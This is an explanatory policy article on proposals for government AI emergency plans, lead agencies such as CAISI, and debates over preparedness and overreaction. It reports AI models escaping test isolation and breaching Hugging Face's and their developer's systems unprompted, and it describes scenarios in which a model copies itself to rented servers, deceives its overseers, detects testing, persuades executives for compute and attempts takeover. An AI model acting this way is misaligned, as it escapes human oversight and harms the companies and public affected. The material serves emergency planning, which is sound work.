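# Proposals for national AI emergency offices and response plans

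## What governments are being asked to prepare

AI emergency preparedness is the work a government does in advance so that it can act quickly when an artificial intelligence system threatens severe harm. Most countries already do this for floods, epidemics, nuclear accidents and large cyberattacks. Officials write plans, decide who will be in charge, rehearse, and check that they have the equipment and legal powers they would need. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and legislators have proposed that governments do the same for AI. Most proposals come from the United States, but the idea has support elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a September 2024 statement in which an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

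The proposals are mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a thief could therefore use a model for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent, and that nobody can "unrelease" weights once they have spread.

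Many proposals also cover loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. The system might have copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach, or it might keep evading attempts to shut it down.

Two American bodies come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department and is part of the department's standards agency, NIST. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps federal agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services defend their networks. Roughly speaking, CISA's staff know how to run an emergency response, while the people who understand AI models work at CAISI.

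### Incidents and emergencies

An AI emergency is an event or discovery involving an AI system that threatens severe harm and calls for government action within hours to weeks. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Most incidents are not emergencies. Globaia's *The Risks* cites 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year before 2022, using figures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports. These counts depend on press coverage, so they are a poor measure of how much harm AI does, but they give some idea of what a typical incident is like. Booth (2026), in TIME, lists deepfake scams and delusions brought on by chatbots among the kinds that have been rising. These can do great damage to the people involved, but police, courts and regulators deal with them over months, and few require a government decision within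 a week.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, published the definitions usually used to grade such events. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) divides events first by whether harm has happened, then by how bad it is or could be.

| OECD term | Has harm happened? | What kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm that would make the event an incident |
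| Serious AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm that would make it a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Yes | Injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or serious injury to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious breaches of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
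| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

Near misses count as hazards on this scale, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them among incidents, which it defines as events that "did or could have caused harm". The wider definition suits emergency planning better, because a near miss may be the only warning a government gets.

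A more important difference is that the OECD's grades don't account for urgency. A court may find years later that a biased benefits system seriously violated thousands of people's rights. That is a serious AI incident, but it never needed an emergency response. If a foreign intelligence service is copying a model's weights, a response is needed within hours, even though nobody has yet been harmed in the ways that matter most. The grades are useful for describing how much damage an emergency has done or might do, but officials cannot use them to decide whether to activate a plan.

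Several writers draw that line in different places. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the legal scholar Jon Truby reserves the term for an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and is more than any single country can cope with. This is close to the OECD's definition of a disaster, except that the harm need not have happened yet. The test makes sense for Truby's purpose, which is deciding when to call in the United Nations, but a national government that waited for it to be met would start very late. Truby also includes events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, and any definition should do the same, since proof may come late or never.

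A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. That threshold for harm is far below a disaster but higher than the OECD's for a "serious incident", which a single death is enough to meet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divides loss of control into degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events whose harm is too small or too brief to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident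 needs more than a national response.

### Four test cases

If a popular chatbot stops working for an afternoon and businesses lose money, the outage is strictly an AI incident, because the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. It is not an emergency, since the company's engineers will restore the service and a government can do nothing useful in the meantime. But real emergencies may start the same way. Truby expects the first signs of many to look like a generic outage or security failure, with AI's role becoming clear only later. Governments therefore need to make one modest preparation even for outages like this, which is to ensure that somebody can quickly find out from the company whether something more serious is happening.

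An attack in which a criminal gang uses AI to write malware and break into a hospital is harder to classify. The OECD treats misuse as a form of use, so this is an AI incident, and a serious one if a patient dies. If the hospital recovers its systems and nobody is badly hurt, it may not qualify as serious, because the OECD's wording requires the disruption of infrastructure to be irreversible. Responders would isolate the network, restore the data and look for the culprits, much as they would after any other break-in, and existing cyber plans cover all of that. The attack becomes an AI emergency when it threatens severe harm on a large scale and stopping it requires action on the AI itself, such as cutting the gang off from the model it is using against hundreds of targets at once. The boundary is blurred, and officials may have to run cyber and AI responses side by side.

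An AI system can also cause a breach without a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, had got past the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Globaia classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the models compromised real systems, and that seems right. Whether such a breach is also an emergency depends on whether the system is still running, whether it has left copies elsewhere, and which other companies it has entered. A government will not know these things in the first hours, so the sensible course is to treat the breach as an emergency until the developer can answer those questions. If the answers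 are reassuring, officials can step the response down and handle the rest as an incident.

The last case involves no harm. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how Anthropic instead gave about 50 industry partners access so they could strengthen their defences. On the OECD's scale this is at most a serious hazard. This case is also why the definition of an emergency includes the words "or discovery", since test results alone can show that severe harm is close. If a rival will release a similar model next week, for example, the discovery is an emergency. But if the weights are secure and no other developer is near the same ability, the discovery is an uncomfortable but ordinary policy problem, because a government has months to decide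 what to do.

The US government has already used a tool designed for trade to respond, on an emergency timescale, to what AI models might make possible. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported that night. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

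### A plan, a lead, practice and something to use

Most proposals ask for some version of four things.

The basic document governments are being asked to prepare is a contingency plan, which sets out in advance who will respond to a possible event, when and with what means. The plan needs triggers, which are observations that put it into effect or move the response to a higher level. Many authors instead use the word "playbook", both for guides to a government's rules and powers and for step-by-step instructions for containing an incident.

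A government also needs to choose, before a crisis, a lead agency to coordinate or command the response. It needs to run exercises too. The most common type is the tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a fictional crisis to test whether the plan and the division of roles work. Finally, it needs response capabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a function paired with a target, meaning something a government can do to a specific thing. By this definition, "cut off a data centre's computing power" is a capability, but "respond to rogue AI" is not.

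The proposals largely agree on the first three. Wasil and colleagues, who assessed the federal government's readiness in 2024, recommend formal plans with triggers, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of duties among agencies. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) recommend contingency plans, CAISI as the lead agency for AI risks, and regular tabletop exercises with companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have arrangements for agencies to work together, and have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024.

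The lists differ on response capabilities. The fourth item in that rating is whether a country has handled actual AI incidents, which measures past work rather than the options available to it. Egan and colleagues concentrate on connections between agencies and companies. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, goes further and wants technical tools such as protocols for shutting models down. Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt a dangerous model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours of the warning signs, which requires someone to have the power to order it. The lists differ because plans and exercises take some staff time, whereas companies will fight a power to switch off their products.

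A hypothetical example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how these preparations depend on each other. An unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's network onto computers rented from a cloud provider. Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom it should consult, and what legal powers the government could use to stop the model.

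A prepared government would have a plan that includes the trigger "credible report that model weights have left a developer's network", and the developer would know which number to call. The lead agency would take the call, find out which provider is renting out the machines that hold the weights, and bring in the police and the intelligence services. It would have the legal power to order the provider to disconnect those machines and preserve their records. The government and the provider would also have agreed on a way to verify such orders, after an exercise some months earlier showed that the provider's night staff could not tell a real order from a fake one.

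If any one of these pieces is missing, the response slows down or fails. Without the legal power, officials can only ask the provider for help. Without a lead agency, one department may want the machines shut off at once while another wants them left running so it can trace where else the model has gone. If nobody has held the exercise, the night shift may ignore the order when it arrives.

### Preparing and regulating

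Regulation is meant to prevent AI emergencies by giving companies duties in normal times, such as testing models, guarding the weights and telling the authorities about problems. Preparation is mostly about what the government itself will do if those duties fail, or if it never imposed any. Truby writes that preventing an emergency is "only half the job". The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, makes the same point about laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require companies to report AI incidents, saying that "reporting is not response". A report can reach the right office on time when nobody there has instructions or authority to act on it.

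People who oppose AI regulation can still support preparation. Egan and colleagues wrote for an American administration that was hostile to new rules, and they present preparedness as a way to manage AI risks without "onerous regulations". That administration had already accepted part of the case. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST and CAISI presentation, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine.

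In practice the two overlap more than this suggests. Wasil and colleagues conclude that preparation for the theft of model weights has to be mostly preventive, because a government can do so little afterwards. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, also recommends stronger protection of weights and a better safety culture. Some response options exist only if companies build them beforehand. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the shutdown bill, wants the law to require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle or switch off their most powerful systems. Lieu sees the export order of June 2026 as evidence of the need, since it left officials with no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown: "Emergencies are the wrong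 time to invent procedure." Such a requirement is regulation in the ordinary sense, even though its purpose is response.

### What the United States had in 2023

When these proposals began, the US government had many emergency plans but none for AI. The National Response Framework set out how federal agencies work together in any kind of disaster. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which DHS published in 2016, was more specific and named a lead agency for each part of the response. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, would pursue attackers, DHS would help victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would handle intelligence. Officials could have used that plan for the gang in the hospital's network and for much of the response to a theft of model weights. But under the plan, nobody was responsible for judging whether a model was dangerous or for having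 it stopped.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government of their plans, explain how they protected the weights, and share the results of their safety tests, according to Wasil and colleagues. The government still had no agreed procedure for responding to an alarming result. By then it had a White House office for pandemics, whose duties included making sure that plans existed for specific threats, but it had no such office for AI. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that AI risk did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's regular review of how ready the country is for disasters.

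## The argument for planning ahead of an AI emergency

The argument for writing AI emergency plans now has four premises: severe AI emergencies are plausible, normal policymaking is too slow to deal with one, governments can prepare much of the response without knowing which emergency will come, and preparing costs little compared with improvising. If these are true, a government should plan even for emergencies it thinks will probably never happen, as it does for nuclear accidents. Wasil and colleagues made most of this argument in their July 2024 study, though the best figures on how slowly governments make policy came later.

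### Are severe emergencies plausible?

Wasil and colleagues do not estimate how likely any emergency is. They ask only whether it is plausible, because they think experts may not agree about these risks until an emergency is dangerously close. Their scenarios rest on five assumptions:

- AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research.
- AI systems could develop abilities that threaten national security.
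- They could become agents that pursue goals.
- Their abilities could improve faster than the techniques for controlling them.
- Developers might be unable to control which goals the agents pursue.

If even some of these are true, they argue, the government has something to prepare for.

Events since 2024 support the assumption about dangerous abilities more clearly than the others. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, according to Egan and colleagues. Most virologists in a survey had expected that no model would outperform a top team until after 2030. Answering questions about laboratory work is still some way from making a pathogen. The evidence on hacking is more direct, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems in 2026.

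The break-in at Hugging Face also bears on the assumptions about agents and control. OpenAI says the models also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. This is a single incident, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so it is weak evidence about models in ordinary use. It is harder to say what it shows about the models' goals, because the test required them to hack, but nobody had told them to hack these systems.

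The evidence partly supports the assumption about AI research, as companies use their own models for a growing share of the work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its use in speeding up AI research. The group expects this to become a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, but many other researchers doubt it.

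AI companies apparently find severe emergencies plausible too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that they were preparing for the aftermath of a worst case. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* names Anthropic and OpenAI among those running scenarios about a runaway AI. A company that plans for public revolt is partly protecting itself, so these reports are weak evidence of how likely the worst case is.

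### Three scenarios

Wasil and colleagues used a five-step method. They identified a national security threat, wrote a plausible story about it, listed ways for the government to detect it, listed ways to respond to it or prevent it, and then looked for gaps.

Their loss-of-control story begins at a company whose newest model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive the scientists overseeing it and can tell when it is being tested. The safety team asks for a slowdown. The company's leaders refuse, fearing that a less careful competitor will build more advanced AI first, and they hand more and more of the research to the model. Within days or months the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the security around it. It persuades executives to give it more computing power and eventually tries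 to take over.

Wasil and colleagues concede that this takeover is quite unlikely. They use the story to identify when a government could still act, which is before the research gets out of control. They expect that, after the emergency measures of the first 48 hours, the United States would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China.

In the theft scenario, the developer is more careful and plans to stop work on a similar model for at least a few months while it looks for safeguards. Before it finds any, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. It may lose control of them, or keep control and attack other countries. Detection helps little unless it comes before the theft, so the study relies on intelligence agencies noticing the plan to steal the weights. The government could then lock down the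 data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations.

In the third story, a company that considers AI risks overblown publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons. Its engineers have added safeguards, but some of its scientists doubt that these will hold, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around them. The model then helps people with little expertise make weapons and buy the materials without alerting the firms that screen orders. Since nobody can recall published weights, the government would have to act before publication. It could forbid publication of the most dangerous models or require their developers to show that the risks are acceptable.

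Working through these stories, Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every stage. Company employees are often the first to see a danger, and the government may hear about it late or never. In 2024 developers had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not something alarming that a researcher happened to notice during training. President Trump ended even this limited duty in January 2025 when he rescinded the order behind it.

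Even when information reaches the government, it may not lead to action. A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior official may not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. Officials who do understand the danger would have few prepared options.

The ten recommendations follow from these gaps. "Escalation" here means getting the information to officials who can act on it.

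| Recommendation | Stage it would improve |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with staff at frontier AI companies | Detection |
| A hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency | Detection, escalation |
| Government auditors based inside the companies | Detection |
| An AI emergency unit | Detection, escalation, response |
| More expertise and awareness of threats among officials | Detection, escalation, response |
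| Written plans for specific scenarios, with triggers | Escalation, response |
| Regular drills | Escalation, response |
| Stronger protection of model weights | Prevention |
| Clearer duties for each agency | Response |
| Coordination with other countries | Not specified |

Half of these measures are at least partly meant to detect problems. The interviews might be monthly and cover researchers at the top three to five developers. The auditors would work like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, attending meetings and seeing information that outsiders cannot. For the hotline, the government could add trained people to a line that CISA, DHS or the FBI already runs.

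Wasil and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves and reasoned about how the government would cope. They did not run an exercise, time a response or count how often officials miss warnings, and scenarios written to expose gaps will usually expose some. The gaps are still better supported than the scenarios, because anyone can check whether a law requires a report or an agency has a plan.

### How long rules and laws take

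Egan and colleagues give figures on how slowly the US government can act. Federal agencies typically allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, and the whole rulemaking process usually takes two to three years. Congress took more than a year to pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip manufacturing.

They compare this with the 180 days between President Trump's executive order on AI in January 2025 and the AI Action Plan it commissioned. During that time, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. The best score on SimpleBench, a test of basic reasoning on which ordinary people could still beat the models, rose from 41.7 to 62.4 percent. At the end of the 180 days, many of the plan's measures still needed rules, money or new legal powers.

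The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because they can move much faster in an emergency. Egan and colleagues list several examples. In March 2020 Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its large COVID-19 relief package, in slightly over a week. Agencies can shorten or skip the comment period if they have "good cause". In 2024 CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw.

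But CISA could order the product disconnected only because Congress had created that power ten years earlier and everyone knew what disconnecting it meant. Officials facing a dangerous AI model might have to work out what to order and whether the law allows it. This is why Egan and colleagues want policy playbooks that list the available powers and the decision-makers to inform. Ordinary rulemaking is slow, which is a good reason to do that work early, even though an emergency response would not normally go through it.

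### Preparing for an unknown emergency

Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for the wrong threat. Influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms and were of little use against COVID-19.

Wasil and colleagues think that specific scenarios are easier to prepare for than vague notions of risk. This can be true alongside the point above if officials use the scenarios to find tasks that keep recurring. In all three stories, whatever the details, the government needs a quick way to reach the company and someone who can judge an early warning. Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. In a small trial of this approach, Mengesha and colleagues judged that 12 of 13 capabilities could not be improvised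 in time, although they did the rating themselves and covered only a fifth of their list.

Some of the arrangements needed for an emergency response already exist. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty. Actions against the AI system itself are harder to prepare in general terms. For example, halting a company's project doesn't help once a foreign state has a copy of the model.

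The claim that preparation is cheap has the least evidence behind it. Wasil and colleagues say that governments can invest in it "without affecting innovation", but they do not estimate the cost of their recommendations. *Preparedness* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, draws a comparison with Hurricane Milton, for which Florida's governor declared an emergency in most of the state days before landfall. Florida, however, has forecasts and long experience of hurricanes. The paper also mentions the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, but that estimate does not show how much a plan would have saved.

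Plans, contact lists and drills mostly take staff time. Even the $59.2 million in funding for CAISI that Egan and colleagues discuss equals about 0.05 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024. Other preparations would be expensive. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could require companies to keep the weights of the most capable models in data centres cut off from outside networks, which would also slow the companies' work.

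Plans also need updating. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years without a substantive revision, and a draft update from late 2024 was still not final in November 2025. An outdated plan may be worse than it looks, because officials will assume the problem is taken care of.

### Does planning draw effort from prevention?

Few people understand AI well enough to work on either prevention or emergency response, so time spent on one may leave less for the other. The strongest support for this objection comes from Wasil and colleagues, who want preparations for two of their three scenarios to be mainly preventive. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the government should bother with the rest.

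In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments may be neglecting dangers such as pandemics, and that it would be "highly counterproductive" to relabel these as AI risks and prioritize measures aimed at AI. On this view, better screening of orders for dangerous biological materials would do more good than an AI emergency plan, because it works against every attacker.

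One reply is that preparedness includes prevention. Wasil and colleagues use the word that way. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, China's Emergency Response Law also puts prevention and preparedness together in the first of its four phases. This definition removes the contradiction but does not increase the number of experts.

A better reply is that much of the work serves both prevention and response. An auditor inside a company may spot a weakness before anyone exploits it, and can also tell the government what is happening during a crisis. Planning also shows where prevention matters most. Wasil and colleagues worked through a scenario in which a model is stolen and concluded that protecting the weights had to come first.

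Prevention may also be unavailable, as in the loss-of-control story, where the company refuses to slow down. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If that is right, a government that relied on prevention alone could reach the crisis without rules or a response plan. The objection is still useful for setting priorities, because money should go to prevention first where a response would be hopeless, as with model weights that anyone can download.

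### Does it invite overreaction?

Planning for emergencies may make governments too ready to declare them. Kapoor and Narayanan make the best case for this worry in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their essay is about restrictions on AI companies, but many emergency plans would lead to such restrictions.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. An emergency order to withdraw a model because criminals might misuse it could do all three. They also expect such measures to escalate. Since openly available models are only months behind the best ones, a government that tries to stop a dangerous ability from spreading will soon need to restrict open models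 and license new releases. They compare this with the US government's campaign against encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The objection is also about evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. They include catastrophic misalignment, a disaster in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

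Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. Tracking the asteroid in the meantime was still sensible, and working out how to deflect it would have been too, because neither activity restricts anyone. Most of the ten recommendations likewise restrict no one. Narayanan and Kapoor also support early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, as policies that would help whatever happens to AI. AI Futures Project rejects the idea that governments can set speculative risks aside, but the case for planning does not depend on its being right about that.

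Being unprepared can also cause overreaction. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 killed nobody, yet after it and the far worse disaster at Chernobyl, approvals of new American reactors stopped for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues fear that one badly handled AI incident could have a similar effect. But the containment at Three Mile Island worked as designed and the backlash came anyway, so preparation may not always prevent overreaction. The export order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models for everyone, is a better example of what can happen when officials have no narrower measure ready.

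The objection still applies to the most drastic measures. Wasil and colleagues expect nationalisation after a loss-of-control warning, but they do not say when it would end. Egan and colleagues note that critics have already faulted federal agencies for overusing expedited rules and for using them to push through controversial regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary powers to say in advance where they would stop. An emergency plan is a good place to set those limits, since its drafters can specify how much evidence a shutdown requires and when the order expires.

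## Which office should be in charge

Even if a plan specifies how much evidence a shutdown requires, somebody has to judge the evidence and give the order. Proposals for a lead agency often leave it unclear how much of this the agency would do itself, because they don't distinguish between watching, coordinating and giving orders. Watching means following what AI models can do, receiving reports of trouble and working out which ones are serious. Coordinating means getting the agencies involved to share what they know and agree on a response. Giving orders means compelling a company or another agency to take an action such as disconnecting a machine.

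Watching for an AI emergency, coordinating the response and issuing orders have different requirements, so an office that is good at one may be unable to do another. Watching requires staff who understand AI models and whom the companies will talk to. Coordinating requires a senior official, because a junior one cannot settle a dispute between the FBI and the Commerce Department. Issuing orders requires legal authority, which an office may lack even if its staff are skilled and senior.

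Most of the proposed offices would monitor and coordinate but could not order a company to do anything. The main exception is in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025), which models its agency on the American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

| Proposed office | Watching | Coordinating | Giving orders |
|---|---|---|---|
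| AI emergency unit (Wasil and colleagues) | Forecasts dangerous capabilities | Works with other departments | No, it alerts national security advisers |
| CAISI as lead agency (Egan and colleagues) | Tests models and advises other agencies | Leads on technical questions | No |
| White House working group (Egan and colleagues) | Relies on CAISI | Brings the security agencies together | No, it prepares options for those who can |
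| Incident agency (Ortega) | Receives reports within 24 hours and investigates | Coordinates containment | Yes, it can make companies improve their security |

Even Ortega's agency would issue orders mainly after an incident, to prevent the next one. During the emergency, its job would be to coordinate.

### An emergency unit like the pandemic office

Wasil and colleagues cite the work of the White House pandemic office as an example of what their unit would do. That office is responsible for detecting biological threats, keeping the president informed and coordinating agencies.

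A unit built on this model would be cheap and close to the president. It would have to rely on CAISI and the companies for most of its technical knowledge, and it could only ask other agencies to use their powers. Its survival would also depend on each new president, and a statute alone would probably not protect it. Congress wrote the pandemic office into law in December 2022, yet the Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025.

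### CAISI for expertise, the White House for coordination

Egan and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. They call CAISI the "interagency lead" for AI risks, but it would mainly provide expertise by testing models and advising other agencies, which would remain responsible for their own fields. A separate working group, run jointly by the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, would coordinate the security agencies, write the policy playbooks and report to Congress, initially every three months.

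The proposed working group is modeled on the Cyber Response Group, which a presidential memorandum set up in 2016. Senior officials from the security agencies meet there regularly to try to resolve problems before they become emergencies. After a serious attack, the group can set up a second group to run the response, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, when hackers entered federal agencies' networks through a software supplier. By then the Cyber Response Group had lasted through a change of president on the basis of a memorandum alone, a better record than that of the pandemic office, which was created by statute.

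CAISI is the obvious choice for monitoring because the companies already work with it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their models' safeguards. But this cooperation is voluntary, and giving CAISI the power to issue orders could discourage it. According to a report that Egan and colleagues cite, lawyers advised one developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because helping might expose it to liability and regulation. Companies would have even more reason to hold back if the people testing their models could also shut those models down.

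### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has become weaker since Egan and colleagues proposed this role for it in November 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP gives its operating budget as $15 million. Both figures are roughly a quarter or less of the $59.2 million that Egan and colleagues recommend. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

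Low pay makes hiring difficult. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its own evaluation team.

The centre also has no permanent head. A director appointed in April 2026 lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has done both jobs since.

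ABC News reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had already written to the White House on June 26, in the *CAISI Letter* (2026), about reports that the centre had been told to stop releasing test results. The halt may not have been immediate or complete, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter.

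The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

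Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press they fear the White House could alter or mute its findings out of deference to the AI industry. Both could be right, which is a good reason to keep monitoring and coordination in separate offices. A coordinator needs to be close to the president, but a testing body is of little use in an emergency if nobody believes its results.

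CAISI's official mandate does not include commanding an emergency response. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with companies, leading unclassified tests for national security risks and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Congress has not authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026, so the executive branch can rename it, move it or close it.

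Several members of Congress want to give CAISI a firmer basis. The draft that FedScoop describes would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The House Science Committee advanced a bill that same month to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to giving the centre emergency work. It would have the centre consult DHS and CISA and produce a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents that involve AI, but the centre's mission would still be to help develop voluntary best practices. These measures would make CAISI more durable but would not put it in charge of responding to emergencies.

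Coordination now falls to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump announced in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. They have more than enough rank to settle a dispute between agencies. However, the group's remit is government engagement with AI in general, including outreach to consumers and religious organisations. An announcement also cannot give the group new legal power over companies, so its members would have to rely on the powers of their own departments.

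### A new agency, or a lead for each kind of crisis

Congress could instead create an agency with its own staff, budget and powers. The best argument for doing so comes from the history of aviation. Before the Federal Aviation Administration opened in 1958, several agencies and the military shared responsibility for air safety, which according to Egan and colleagues led to conflict between them and weak enforcement. They use this history to show that regulation can build public trust, but it also supports putting one body in charge.

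The drawback of a new agency is the time it would take to set up. It needs a law, then premises, procedures and the same scarce experts that CAISI struggles to hire. Congress can give powers to an existing department sooner. In 2014 it authorized DHS to issue emergency cyber orders to federal agencies, four years before it created CISA, which now issues them.

The other option is to name a different lead for each kind of crisis, as Britain does for emergencies in general. In the United States, the health department might take charge if someone used AI to make a pathogen, CISA if an AI system attacked the power grid, and the FBI if a spy stole model weights. These agencies already have budgets, powers and round-the-clock staff, and they will still exist under the next president.

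But the approach requires officials to know what kind of crisis they face, and in the first hours of an AI emergency they may not. Also, no existing department is the obvious one to handle loss of control. Wasil and colleagues ask for clearer duties partly because they expect AI emergencies to involve several departments.

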